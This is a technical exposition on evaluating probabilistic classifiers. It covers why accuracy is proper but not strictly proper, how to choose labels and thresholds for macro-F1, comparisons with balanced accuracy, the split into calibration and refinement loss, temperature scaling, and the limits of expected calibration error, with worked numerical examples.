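Accuracy is proper as a score of the forecast because, as with the penalised scores, no forecast has a lower expected error rate than the true probabilities. Accuracy is not strictly proper, because the first three rows of the table tie.

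Accuracy is "consistent" for the most likely class, which means that naming that class gives the best expected score. *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules* (Resin, 2023) shows that any score that is consistent for some summary of the forecast becomes a proper scoring rule if one first reduces the forecast to that summary. Accuracy is therefore proper when each forecast is reduced to its most likely class. For two classes, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) describes the error rate as "proper, but not strictly proper", because it gives the same score to two forecasts on the same side of one half.

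Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because the true probabilities optimise it but false probabilities can too. The statistician Frank Harrell's post *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* calls accuracy improper in its title, but accuracy meets the post's own description of a proper score as one that the true probabilities optimise. scikit-learn's *SLEP025*, a proposal to stop using accuracy as the library's default score for classifiers, uses the correct term and lists the lack of strict propriety among accuracy's severe deficiencies.

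Harrell's objection to using accuracy to choose features and fit parameters holds regardless of terminology. A new feature that raises the probability of the true class from 0.6 to 0.9 on thousands of cases leaves accuracy unchanged, while one that raises it from 0.49 to 0.51 on a handful of cases can increase accuracy.

Accuracy is proper when the label is the class with the highest predicted probability, but it becomes improper if the labels come from some other rule. Suppose two classes have true probabilities (0.6, 0.4), and the software predicts class 2 whenever its forecast probability exceeds 0.3. An honest forecast then produces label 2, which is right 40% of the time, while a forecast of (0.8, 0.2) produces label 1, which is right 60% of the time.

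### Macro-F1 belongs to the whole test set

If the two halves of a test set are the same size, accuracy on the whole set is the average of the accuracies on the halves, but F1 on the whole set generally isn't the average of the two F1 scores.

| | First half: predicted / right | F1 | Second half: predicted / right | F1 | F1 on all 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 900 / 100 | 0.200 | 80 / 80 | 0.889 | 0.305 |
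| Classifier B | 10 / 10 | 0.182 | 100 / 88 | 0.880 | 0.632 |

A has the higher F1 on each half, but its overall F1 is less than half of B's. The 800 false positives in the first half lower A's F1 far more when they are counted in the same denominator as the second half. This reversal can't happen with accuracy, log loss or the Brier score, which are averages over cases. Macro-F1 is a mean of F1 scores like these, so what one label adds to it depends on all the other labels.

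### The best label for macro-F1

The contribution of one label is still easy to calculate. For class k, let P(k) be the share of cases that truly belong to the class, Q(k) the share that the classifier predicts to be in it, and TP(k) the share that are both. Then

F1(k) = 2TP(k) / (P(k) + Q(k))

Take one more case, which makes up a share ε of the test set and belongs to class k with probability p(k). Labelling it k raises Q(k) by ε and raises TP(k) by εp(k) on average. It does not change P(k), which depends only on the true classes. Subtracting the old F1 from the new one gives

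change in F1(k) = ε (2p(k) − F1(k)) / (P(k) + Q(k) + ε)

With a large test set the ε in the denominator is negligible. The F1 scores of the other classes stay as they were, so the best label is the class with the largest

gain(k) = (2p(k) − F1(k)) / (P(k) + Q(k))

Every case must get some label, so if all the gains are negative, the least negative one wins.

Suppose three classes have F1 scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, and P + Q values of 1.65, 0.26 and 0.09. The forecast for the next case is (0.75, 0.05, 0.20), and these probabilities are correct.

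| Class | p | F1 | P + Q | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.65 | (1.50 − 0.9)/1.65 = 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.26 | (0.10 − 0.5)/0.26 = −1.54 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.09 | (0.40 − 0.3)/0.09 = 1.11 |

Predicting class 3 raises expected macro-F1 the most, even though class 3 has a 20% chance of being right and class 1 has a 75% chance. Class 3 is small, so one label changes its F1 about 18 times as much as one label changes class 1's. Its F1 is also low enough that a label with a 20% chance of being right improves it. In a test set of 1,000 cases, choosing class 3 over class 1 raises expected macro-F1 by 0.00025 and lowers expected accuracy by 0.00055.

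Ramaswamy, Narasimhan and Agarwal (2015), in *Consistent Classification Algorithms for Multi-class Non-Decomposable Performance Metrics*, prove a much more general version of this rule. If the true probabilities vary continuously from case to case, any smooth score built from the confusion matrix has a best classifier that computes a weighted sum of the probabilities for each possible label and picks the label with the largest sum. The weights are the slopes of the score at the best achievable confusion matrix. Their theorem gives the rule above when the score is macro-F1. Flores, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Pandora's Regret*, get the same rule by working out how one extra true or false positive changes each class's F1.

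The rule is circular because its F1 scores depend on the labels it produces. The best labelling must satisfy the rule, but so can one that is only locally best, because macro-F1 is not a concave function of the confusion matrix.

### True probabilities with the wrong labels

The next example uses a test set of 1,000 cases of three kinds and a classifier whose probabilities are exactly right.

| Number of cases | True probabilities (A, B, C) | Top class |
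|---|---|---|
| 800 | (0.95, 0.05, 0) | A |
| 100 | (0.10, 0.90, 0) | B |
| 100 | (0.60, 0, 0.40) | A |

On average, 830 cases belong to A, 130 to B and 40 to C. If the classifier labels each case with its most probable class, it never predicts C, so C's F1 is zero. If it instead labels the last group C, it gets 40 of those cases right rather than 60. The scores below use expected counts.

| Labels for the last group | F1 for A | F1 for B | F1 for C | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
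|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (top class) | 0.948 | 0.783 | 0 | 0.577 | 0.91 |
| C | 0.933 | 0.783 | 0.571 | 0.762 | 0.89 |

Both rows use the same forecasts, so their log loss and Brier scores are identical. Macro-F1 rises by 0.185 only because the labelling rule changes. So even when the probabilities are true, labelling each case with its most probable class may not maximise macro-F1, and here it falls far short.

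The example also shows that macro-F1 is not a proper score of the forecast. A second classifier that misreports the last group's probabilities as (0.40, 0, 0.60), and labels each case with its most probable class, gets a macro-F1 of 0.762. Its log loss and Brier score are both 0.008 worse than those of the classifier that reports the true probabilities, yet it has the higher macro-F1 when both use top-class labels.

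### Half the best F1

With two classes, if the score is the F1 of the positive class, labelling a case positive raises the score when its probability p of being positive is above half of F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that for calibrated probabilities the best threshold is half the best F1 that any threshold can achieve. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) gets the same result by setting the slope of F1 to zero. F1 never exceeds 1, so the best threshold never exceeds 0.5, and on a hard problem it is much lower.

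Lipton and colleagues point out that the label that maximizes F1 for one patient or document can depend on which others are in the batch. A case with a probability of 0.1 should get a positive label if every other case has a lower probability. In a large batch where every other case has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the same case should get a negative label.

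Their result applies directly to multilabel problems, where a case can have several labels or none, so each label has its own threshold. When each case gets exactly one label, the classes compete, and what matters is which gain is larger. With two classes and macro-F1 over both, setting the two gains equal gives this threshold for class 1:

p(1) = [(P(1) + Q(1))(2 − F1(2)) + (P(2) + Q(2)) F1(1)] / 4

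Suppose there are two classes, and class 1 makes up 10% of both the cases and the predictions and has an F1 of 0.5, which gives class 2 an F1 of 0.944. The macro-F1 threshold for labeling a case class 1 is then 0.278. This is slightly above 0.25, which would be best for class 1's F1 alone, because each new class 1 label takes one away from class 2.

With more than two classes there is no single threshold to tune. Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints*, note that a general search may involve as many as K² parameters for K classes. Macro-F1 needs only two per class, because each class's gain is a straight line in p(k), with slope 2/(P + Q) and offset F1/(P + Q). A simple approach is to label each validation case with its most probable class, calculate the F1 scores and class totals, relabel with the rule, and repeat,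 keeping the best labelling found. This can overshoot at first, because the rule may favour a class with no predictions, whose F1 is zero, for almost any case.

### What macro-F1 rewards when classes are imbalanced

It helps to write macro-F1 as a bill for errors. One minus F1(k) equals (FP(k) + FN(k))/(P(k) + Q(k)), and each wrong label counts against two classes. If the true class is i and the label is j, the error therefore adds

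(1/K) × [1/(P(i) + Q(i)) + 1/(P(j) + Q(j))]

to 1 − macro-F1, per unit share of cases. Errors that involve a small class on either side are expensive.

Balanced accuracy, the other common choice for imbalanced data, is the mean of the recalls of the K classes and is often called macro recall. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows that its penalty for an error on a case of true class i is 1/(K P(i)), where P(i) is the share of class i, whatever the wrong label is. The next table compares the penalties for three classes with shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, when the classifier predicts each class as often as it occurs.

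| Error | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True A, label B | 1 | 0.37 | 2.0 |
| True B, label A | 1 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| True A, label C | 1 | 0.37 | 16.9 |
| True C, label A | 1 | 33.3 | 16.9 |

Balanced accuracy falls only slightly when the classifier mistakes a common case for a rare one, and 90 times as much when it mistakes a rare case for a common one. Macro-F1 penalizes both mistakes equally. So if false alarms for a rare class are a problem, macro-F1 reflects that and balanced accuracy mostly doesn't.

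For balanced accuracy, the best label is the class with the largest p(k)/P(k), its probability divided by its share of the test set. In the test set with 830, 130 and 40 cases, take an extra case with probabilities (0.90, 0, 0.10). The ratios are 1.08 for A and 2.5 for C, so C is the better label for balanced accuracy. Under macro-F1, with the improved labels from before, the gains are 0.53 for A and −2.65 for C, so A is better. Balanced accuracy isn't proper with top-class labels either, but its weights depend only on the class shares, so a user can fix them in advance, whereas the weights in macro-F1 also depend on how well the classifier performs.

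Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, lists two more differences between balanced accuracy and macro-F1. First, balanced accuracy doesn't change if one class becomes more common while the classifier's error rates on each class stay the same, but macro-F1 can. In Opitz's example, a classifier gets 15 of 25 cases of class x right and 10 of 15 cases of class y. Doubling the number of y cases leaves balanced accuracy at 0.633 but raises macro-F1 from 0.619 to 0.633. Second, any guesser that ignores the input scores 1/K on balanced accuracy. On macro-F1 it scores at most 1/K, and reaches that only by predicting each class as often as it occurs.

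In practice, macro-F1 gives more than equal weight to rare classes. Lipton and colleagues consider two labels, one that applies to half of the cases and one that applies to a tenth. An uninformative system that predicts both labels for every case can score F1 values of 0.67 and 0.18, for a mean of 0.42. Perfect predictions on the rare label would raise the mean to 0.84, compared with 0.59 for perfect predictions on the common label.

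The preference for rare classes can produce bad predictions when the classifier has no information about them. Lipton and colleagues prove that F1 for such a label is highest when the system predicts it for every case. They observed this in a system that tagged biomedical articles using 26,853 subject terms. For "Humans", the best F1 was 0.916 and the threshold 0.458. For "Platypus", the best F1 was 0.0005, so the threshold was about 0.0002. With thresholds set for macro-F1, the system assigned "Platypus" and a few other very rare terms to more than a third of the test documents, yet the overall score looked fine.

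Single-label problems limit this effect, since every "Platypus" label replaces another label, but the incentive remains. Suppose a calibrated classifier never predicts class k. Its F1 for that class and Q(k) are both zero, so the gain from a first prediction is 2p(k)/P(k). Since p(k) averages P(k) over the cases, the gain is at least 2 for the case with the highest p(k). For a class with P + Q of at least 1, the gain from a label is at most 2. Moving the case out of such a dominant class and into k therefore can't lower expected macro-F1 and nearly always raises it, even if the classifier is only guessing.

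### F1 and the system that predicts more positives

Ferrer has a more basic objection. In the two-class case,

1 − F1 = error rate / (P + Q)

where P and Q refer to the positive class. If two systems make equally many errors on the same data, the one that predicts the positive class more often gets the higher F1. Ferrer illustrates this with 500 positive and 500 negative cases and 250 errors in total.

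| Missed positives | False positives | Error rate | Share predicted positive | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 125 | 125 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 250 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

With 450 errors the gap in F1 is wider, from 0.69 when all of them are false positives to 0.18 when all are misses. The general result replaces the error rate with an expected cost, in which misses can cost more than false positives. F-beta, the variant of F1 that weights recall more or less heavily, divides that cost by a number that rises with the share of positive predictions. Ferrer finds it odd to reward a higher share of positive predictions, since predicting a class more often is not good in itself.

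When two systems make the same number of errors, the one that predicts more positives also misses fewer of them, and F1 scores it higher. F1 can be defended on this ground, since it roughly gives a miss more weight than a false alarm. Ferrer finds that, on good systems, F1 does agree better with an error measure that counts misses double. But it is clearer to choose that double weight explicitly, because the extra weight F1 gives to misses changes with the system being evaluated.

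The effect is more complicated for macro-F1. The values of Q sum to 1, so predicting one class more often means predicting others less often. A classifier gains from Ferrer's effect by moving predictions from large classes, where the denominator changes little relative to its size, to small classes, where it changes a lot.

### Tuning thresholds in practice

Default labels can be so far from the best ones that tuning the threshold often matters more than the choice of model. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) reports an experiment on Galaxy, a synthetic, highly imbalanced dataset with 100,000 examples and a best possible F1 of 67.5%. Without threshold tuning, the best classifier, a support vector machine with cost weights, got 58.0%. Tuning its threshold raised it to the optimum. Logistic regression stayed at or below 56.5% because it couldn't represent the shape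 of the true probabilities.

Yeste and Rosso (2026) give a more realistic case in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*. Their multilabel classifiers detect which of 19 human values, such as security or achievement, each sentence in a news article or party manifesto appeals to. The test set has 14,569 expert-labeled sentences. They compared a default threshold of 0.5, a single threshold tuned for macro-F1 on validation data, and a separate "prevalence-matched" threshold for each value, which predicts that value as often as the annotators used it.

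| Classifier and rule | Macro-F1 | Predicted mentions / true mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Main system, threshold 0.5 | 0.284 | 0.61 |
| Main system, tuned for macro-F1 | 0.335 | 1.28 |
| Main system, prevalence-matched | 0.336 | 1.01 |

Tuning for macro-F1 turned a 39% undercount into a 28% overcount. Prevalence-matched thresholds got the total almost exactly right with the same macro-F1, so a good macro-F1 is little evidence that a classifier's counts are right. Counts matter because social scientists use these classifiers to compare groups of texts. The value "Stimulation" is 4.8 percentage points more common in manifestos than in news according to the expert labels, but 8.5 points more common according to the classifier tuned for macro-F1.

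They explain the overcount with the half-of-F1 rule. F1 ignores the sentences that a system correctly leaves unlabelled, so a low threshold works best for a rare value. The rule gives a threshold of about 0.17, half of the macro-F1 of 0.335. Their tuned thresholds were higher, 0.23 to 0.29, because the raw probabilities in that range were too high. Only 18% to 20% of the validation sentences with those probabilities carried the value, which is close to the rule's 0.17.

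The same study shows how threshold tuning can reverse a ranking. The language model DeBERTa scored higher than RoBERTa when both used the default threshold (0.282 to 0.267) and when both used tuned thresholds (0.317 to 0.309). But RoBERTa with a tuned threshold scored higher than DeBERTa with the default one (0.309 to 0.282). If one team tunes its thresholds and another uses the default, the difference between their macro-F1 scores mostly reflects the tuning.

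Tuning the threshold can also overfit, especially for rare classes. Lipton and colleagues simulated a classifier whose scores carried no information. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 on a million cases and repeated this 10,000 times for each class share. In theory, the best threshold for such a classifier labels every case positive. For very rare classes, however, the chosen threshold often labelled only a small fraction of cases positive, because a few positives that scored highly by chance were enough to give a higher F1.

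### Why people choose macro-F1, and when they should

Opitz collected the reasons authors give for choosing a metric, typically that the labels are imbalanced or that macro-averaging gives every class equal weight. He also reviewed 42 overview papers from recent years of SemEval, an annual set of language-processing competitions, and found that macro-F1 was the most frequent metric. By his count, 10.9% of the papers gave a sensible argument for their metric, 14.3% gave a weak one, and 73.8% gave none or used a stock phrase such as "as is standard". Only 23.8% printed a formula, which matters because two different formulas are called macro-F1.

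Class imbalance alone is a weak reason to prefer macro-F1 to accuracy. If each case matters equally, accuracy is the right summary of the labels however skewed the classes are. If each class matters equally, balanced accuracy fits that aim better than macro-F1. Opitz reanalysed a 2017 tweet-sentiment contest with 37 entries to show that the choice of metric affects who wins. The organisers ranked systems by balanced accuracy, and two tied for first with 68.1. On macro-F1, one winner got 65.4, behind its co-winner and the third- and fifth-placed systems, which all got 66.0. The fifth-placed system also had the highest accuracy and much more even recalls across the three classes.

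Macro-F1 is still useful because it needs only labels. It can score hand-written rules, human annotators and language models that answer with a class name and no probability, while log loss can't. It also makes rare classes count. If a test set of 10,000 cases has ten classes, and one of them has only five cases, finding three of the five instead of two raises macro-F1 by 0.018 and accuracy by 0.0001. This sensitivity makes macro-F1 noisy, but it also means that ignoring a class lowers the score noticeably.

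The third advantage is that macro-F1 penalizes both missing a class's cases and predicting the class too often, whereas balanced accuracy barely penalizes the second. Opitz suggests that this explains its popularity, since a high score requires good results on every class and predictions in roughly the right proportions. Macro-F1 is suitable when the labels will be published, every class matters and there is no better estimate of how serious each error is. Even then, Lipton and colleagues say, reporting precision and recall separately is more informative than reporting F1 alone.

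## Checking how calibration changes each score

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the classes actually occur. Miscalibration raises log loss and the Brier score by very different amounts, and often leaves accuracy and macro-F1 unchanged, so it alone can reverse a ranking of classifiers. A small adjustment after training often removes most of it.

### Three senses of calibration

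With two classes there is only one probability to check, but with three or more, Silva Filho and colleagues distinguish three definitions of calibration that papers often mix up.

- **Top-class calibration** (or confidence calibration) concerns only the highest probability in each forecast. Among all cases whose top class has probability 0.8, that class should be the true one 80% of the time.
- **Class-by-class calibration** concerns each class separately. Among all cases that give class 3 a probability of 0.1, 10% should belong to class 3, and likewise for every other class and probability.
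- **Whole-vector calibration** concerns the full forecast. Among all cases with the forecast (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the three classes should occur 70%, 10% and 20% of the time.

Whole-vector calibration implies the other two, but neither implies whole-vector calibration. For example, a three-class classifier might always give 0.8 to either class 1 or class 2 and 0.1 to each of the other classes. If it is right 80% of the time and the true class is 3 whenever it is wrong, it has top-class calibration. But class 3 then occurs in 20% of cases, twice its predicted probability of 0.1.

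Class-by-class calibration can also hold when the other two fail, as in this example of 40 cases from Silva Filho and colleagues.

| Cases | Forecast | Cases that belong to classes 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4, 2, 4 |
| 10 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3, 4, 3 |
| 10 | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 5, 5, 0 |
| 10 | (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2, 7, 1 |

Class 1 has probability 0.4 in 20 cases and occurs in eight of them, or 40%. Every other predicted probability in the table also matches how often its class occurs. But in the 20 cases where the top class has probability 0.4, that class occurs only seven times, or 35%. None of the four forecasts matches the class shares in the ten cases that received it.

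### Calibration loss and refinement loss

Any proper score splits into a part that recalibration could remove and a part that it couldn't. To see this, group the cases by forecast. For the group with forecast p, let c be the shares of each class among its cases. The group's average loss is S(p; c), the expected loss of p when c holds the true probabilities, and it can't be lower than S(c; c). Averaging over all the groups gives

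average loss = average of [S(p; c) − S(c; c)] + average of S(c; c)

The first term is the calibration loss and the second is the refinement loss. The calibration loss is the excess worked out earlier for each score (the Kullback-Leibler divergence for log loss, the squared distance for the Brier score), with c in place of the true probabilities. In the 40-case example, the squared distance is 0.02 for all four forecasts, so the Brier calibration loss is 0.02 even though each class is calibrated on its own.

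Refinement loss measures how well the forecasts separate the classes, whatever numbers they use. It is zero only if all cases with the same forecast belong to the same class. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that it equals the lowest loss that any function of the forecasts could reach. The best such function replaces p with c, and calibration loss is the reduction in loss from doing so.

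Recalibration can always replace every forecast with the overall class frequencies, so refinement loss can't exceed the loss of the class-frequency baseline. A classifier that does worse than that baseline on log loss or the Brier score must therefore have some calibration loss. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, recommend discarding or recalibrating such a classifier.

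Some refinement loss can be avoided. Silva Filho and colleagues work through ten cases where the true probabilities are known. The model's Brier score is 0.712, of which 0.195 is calibration loss and 0.517 is refinement loss. The best possible model would score 0.450, which is 0.067 less than the refinement loss. This difference arises because the model gives the same forecast to two kinds of cases that have different true probabilities. Adjusting the forecasts can't separate these cases, so removing that part of the loss requires a better model.

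### A classifier that is right 80% of the time and claims 98%

Suppose there are three equally common classes and two classifiers. Model 1 always gives its top class 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, and it is right 80% of the time. Model 2 always gives its top class 0.76 and the others 0.12 each, and it is right 76% of the time. When either model is wrong, the other two classes are equally likely to be correct, so Model 2 is perfectly calibrated and Model 1 is much too confident.

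| | Log loss | of which calibration loss | Brier score | of which calibration loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.937 | 0.298 | 0.389 | 0.049 | 0.80 |
| Model 2 | 0.717 | 0 | 0.394 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Model 1 with (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.639 | 0 | 0.340 | 0 | 0.80 |

Model 2 has the better log loss, while Model 1 has the better Brier score and accuracy. Model 1 also has the higher macro-F1, 0.80 to 0.76, if each model predicts the classes equally often. Once Model 1's probabilities are adjusted to match how often its predictions are correct, it does better on all four scores.

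The next table keeps Model 1's labels fixed and changes only the probability it gives to the top class.

| Probability of the top class | Log loss | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.731 | 0.400 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.639 | 0.340 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.80 |
| 0.98 | 0.937 | 0.389 | 0.80 |
| 0.999 | 1.521 | 0.399 | 0.80 |

In this example, the Brier calibration loss is 1.5 times the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so a confidence of 0.999 adds about as much loss as a confidence of 0.60. Under log loss, a confidence of 0.999 adds almost ten times as much calibration loss as 0.60, because log loss steeply penalizes low probabilities on the true class.

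The table also shows when the two scores disagree. Model 1 falls behind Model 2 on log loss when its confidence exceeds 0.924, but on the Brier score only when it exceeds 0.989. Its actual confidence is 0.98, so it is behind on log loss but ahead on the Brier score. If Model 1 were underconfident instead, the two scores would almost always agree, because it would fall behind at confidences below 0.616 on log loss and below 0.611 on the Brier score.

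### Measuring calibration loss with temperature scaling

In practice almost every forecast is unique, so we can't look up the class shares c for each one. Instead, people usually fit a simple correction and see how much it helps. The most popular correction for neural networks is temperature scaling. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for calibration. A network produces a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant T before the softmax. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1, so it also works when only the probabilities are available.

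A temperature above 1 moves every forecast towards uniform, and one below 1 sharpens it. Model 1 gives its top class odds of 98 to 1 against each competitor, but the observed odds are only 8 to 1. The temperature that corrects this is ln 98 / ln 8, or 2.20.

The procedure for estimating calibration loss, which Ferrer sets out for any proper score, has five steps.

1. Set aside labelled cases that the classifier did not train on, and divide them into a calibration set and a test set.
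2. Compute log loss or the Brier score for the raw forecasts on the test set.
3. Find the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set.
4. Apply this temperature to the test forecasts and compute the same score again.
5. Subtract the new score from the old one. The drop is an estimate of calibration loss, and the score that remains is an estimate of refinement loss.

With enough data, calibration would lower Model 1's log loss by 0.298 (32% of the raw score) and its Brier score by 0.049 (12.5% of the raw score).

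Step 3 is easy because log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so it has a single minimum. Berta and colleagues find it by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains the point where the slope is zero. At the minimum, the average of ln p(y) over the calibration set equals the average of Σ g(k) ln p(k), where p is the raw forecast and g is the rescaled one. Model 1's raw forecasts contain only the values 0.98 and 0.01, so the rescaled top probability must equal the share of top labels that are correct, 0.80.

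The temperature should not be fitted on the test set, because any correction would partly fit the noise there and make the drop in loss look larger than it is. The effect is small with one parameter and thousands of cases, but it grows quickly with the number of parameters.

A more serious limitation is that temperature scaling can only correct confidence that is too high or too low across the board. Berta and colleagues show that it removes all the calibration loss of a linear model in an idealised problem with two equally common classes, each with normally distributed features. If one class is more common, the correction also needs an offset. Ferrer simulated 100,000 cases in ten classes, with 90% of them in the first class. The classifier was ideal, except that its probabilities assumed 90% of cases belonged to the last class. Calibration loss made up 74% of its log loss, and temperature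 scaling removed none of it. Adding an offset for each class removed all of it and cut the error rate from 11% to below 3%.

Real tabular data can show the same weakness. Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025), in *Clustered Calibration*, recalibrated boosted-tree models on six tabular datasets. Temperature scaling lowered the average log loss from 0.376 to 0.346, while Platt scaling, which fits both a slope and an offset, lowered it to 0.300. An analyst who tried only temperature scaling would have missed most of the calibration loss. The drop in log loss therefore measures the improvement from one particular correction, and it usually understates the full calibration loss. If the score gets worse, the correction has overfitted or doesn't suit the problem.

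### Which corrections can change the labels

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, which keeps them in the same order. The top class stays the same in every case, so the confusion matrix, accuracy and macro-F1 with top-class labels don't change. Macro-F1 with tuned labels can change, because the best labelling rule described earlier compares 2p(k) with the class's F1, and temperature scaling changes p(k).

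Class-by-class recalibration fits a separate correction for each class and rescales the results to sum to 1, which can change how the classes rank. Suppose the forecast is (0.45, 0.40, 0.15), and class 1 occurs in only 30% of the cases where its forecast is 0.45, while the other two probabilities are accurate. The correction gives (0.30, 0.40, 0.15), which rescales to (0.353, 0.471, 0.176), so the predicted label changes from class 1 to class 2. Rescaling also raises class 2's accurate 0.40 to 0.471. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that vectors built this way may not be calibrated as a whole.

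Calibration that changes the predicted labels can make them better or worse. Guo and colleagues found that methods that sort each class's probabilities into bins tended to change predictions and reduce accuracy. Lavi and colleagues found both outcomes in image classification. In the table, CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. Dirichlet calibration lets each class's new probability depend on the old probabilities of all the classes.

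| Correction | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, ImageNet | Log loss, ImageNet | Brier score, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5990 | 0.7899 | 1.4776 | 0.4872 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.5990 | 0.7899 | 0.8721 | 0.3015 |
| Vector scaling | 0.5998 | 0.7919 | 0.8784 | 0.2987 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.5146 | 0.0028 | 15.8978 | 1.6724 |

Vector scaling improved accuracy slightly on both datasets. Dirichlet calibration made the ImageNet classifier much worse, probably because the number of parameters grows with the number of classes and there were too few cases per class to fit them. Temperature scaling is safer because it has only one parameter, but it can't correct a classifier that systematically favours some classes.

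The ranking also reverses in the ImageNet columns, where temperature scaling is better than vector scaling on log loss but worse on the Brier score. The choice of score can therefore determine which correction looks best.

### Expected calibration error

Many papers report expected calibration error (ECE) instead of, or alongside, a proper score. In its common multiclass form, it measures top-class calibration. Each case's confidence is the probability of its top class. The method sorts the cases into bins by confidence, often 15 bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct labels:

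ECE = Σ (cases in the bin / N) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|, summing over the bins

All of Model 1's cases fall into one bin, with confidence 0.98 and accuracy 0.80, so its ECE is 0.18. Model 2's is 0.

ECE alone can't rank classifiers, because it measures calibration but not refinement. A forecast that assigns the class frequencies to every case has an ECE of 0, since its top class occurs exactly as often as predicted. This forecast ignores the input, yet its ECE is equal to Model 2's and lower than Model 1's.

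ECE can also get worse when the forecasts improve. Lavi and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size, where an event happens 70% of the time in the first group and 30% in the second. A forecast of 0.5 for everyone has a log loss of 0.693 and an ECE of 0. Forecasting 0.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second lowers log loss to 0.632 because the forecasts are closer to the true rates, but raises ECE to 0.1 because each forecast is still 0.1 away from its group's rate.

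ECE also depends on the number of bins. Suppose half of the predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 70% of the time. Two bins, one for each half, give an ECE of 0.1, but a single bin gives 0 because the average confidence and the overall accuracy are both 0.75. Too many bins can make ECE too high. If a bin contains 20 predictions, and a perfectly calibrated classifier gives each a confidence of 0.8, the expected gap between confidence and accuracy is still about 0.07 by chance.

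Other versions of ECE fix some of these problems. Class-by-class ECE averages a binned error over the classes, and equal-count binning puts the same number of cases in each bin. Binning the whole probability vector would be the most complete check, but with many classes most of the bins would be empty. The class-frequency forecast scores perfectly on all of these versions.

### The case for calibration loss

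Ferrer argues for replacing ECE with the calibration loss of a proper score, for three main reasons. Calibration loss has the same units as the score, so it shows directly how much recalibration would help, which an ECE of 10% does not. Its correction comes from separate data, so the user can compare several corrections and keep the best. It also takes the whole forecast into account. In the ten-class simulation with the wrong class shares, ECE was only 2%, because the top class stayed the same in 90% of cases and its probability changed little. Calibration loss, however, was 74% of log loss and 76% of the Brier score.

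The main objection to calibration loss is that it depends on the correction used to estimate it. Ferrer accepts this but replies that every measure of calibration needs some model of how often the classes occur given the forecast. For example, ECE's bins amount to a correction fitted on the test data.

Some evidence suggests that ECE tracks proper scores fairly well in practice. In the tabular experiments of Lavi and colleagues, the average rank correlation was 0.94 between ECE and the Brier score, and 0.88 between log loss and the Brier score. The correlation with accuracy was −0.83 for ECE and −0.70 for log loss. These figures compare 21 ways of treating the same boosted-tree models, including leaving them unchanged, so they provide little evidence about ranking classifiers that differ in refinement. The paper also used an unusual version of ECE that averages squared gaps over equal-count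 bins, which makes it more like the Brier score. Even so, the paper's own method, which fits a separate correction for each cluster of similar cases, improved log loss by 0.49% and the Brier score by 0.12% on average but worsened ECE by 4.56%.

Estimates of calibration error can also put models in the wrong order. *V-ECE* (2026) ranked eight models on each of 22 two-class datasets by their true and estimated calibration errors. Two estimators that use the test data for both fitting and measuring had rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.72 with the true order. The paper notes that a bias shared by all the models doesn't change their order, so reusing the test data distorts a ranking less than it distorts an estimate of the error's size.

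A raw proper score combines calibration with accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) warns that a complex model can reach a low loss through high accuracy despite poor calibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this mixing as a drawback of both log loss and the Brier score. It is a drawback only when the aim is to measure calibration alone. When comparing classifiers, having both in one number is an advantage, and splitting the score into calibration and refinement loss shows each part separately. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tabular data, takes this approach on 48 two-class datasets, basing its conclusions about probabilities mainly on log loss and the Brier score and using ECE as supporting evidence.

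### When log loss gets worse and accuracy improves

In a well-known example from Guo and colleagues (2017), the test log loss of a 110-layer image network rose late in training on CIFAR-100 while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. They explain that once a network labels nearly all its training cases correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident, and this confidence does not carry over to new cases. A 110-layer network of the same family had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, which temperature scaling cut to 1.3%. LeNet, a much smaller network from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.9%.

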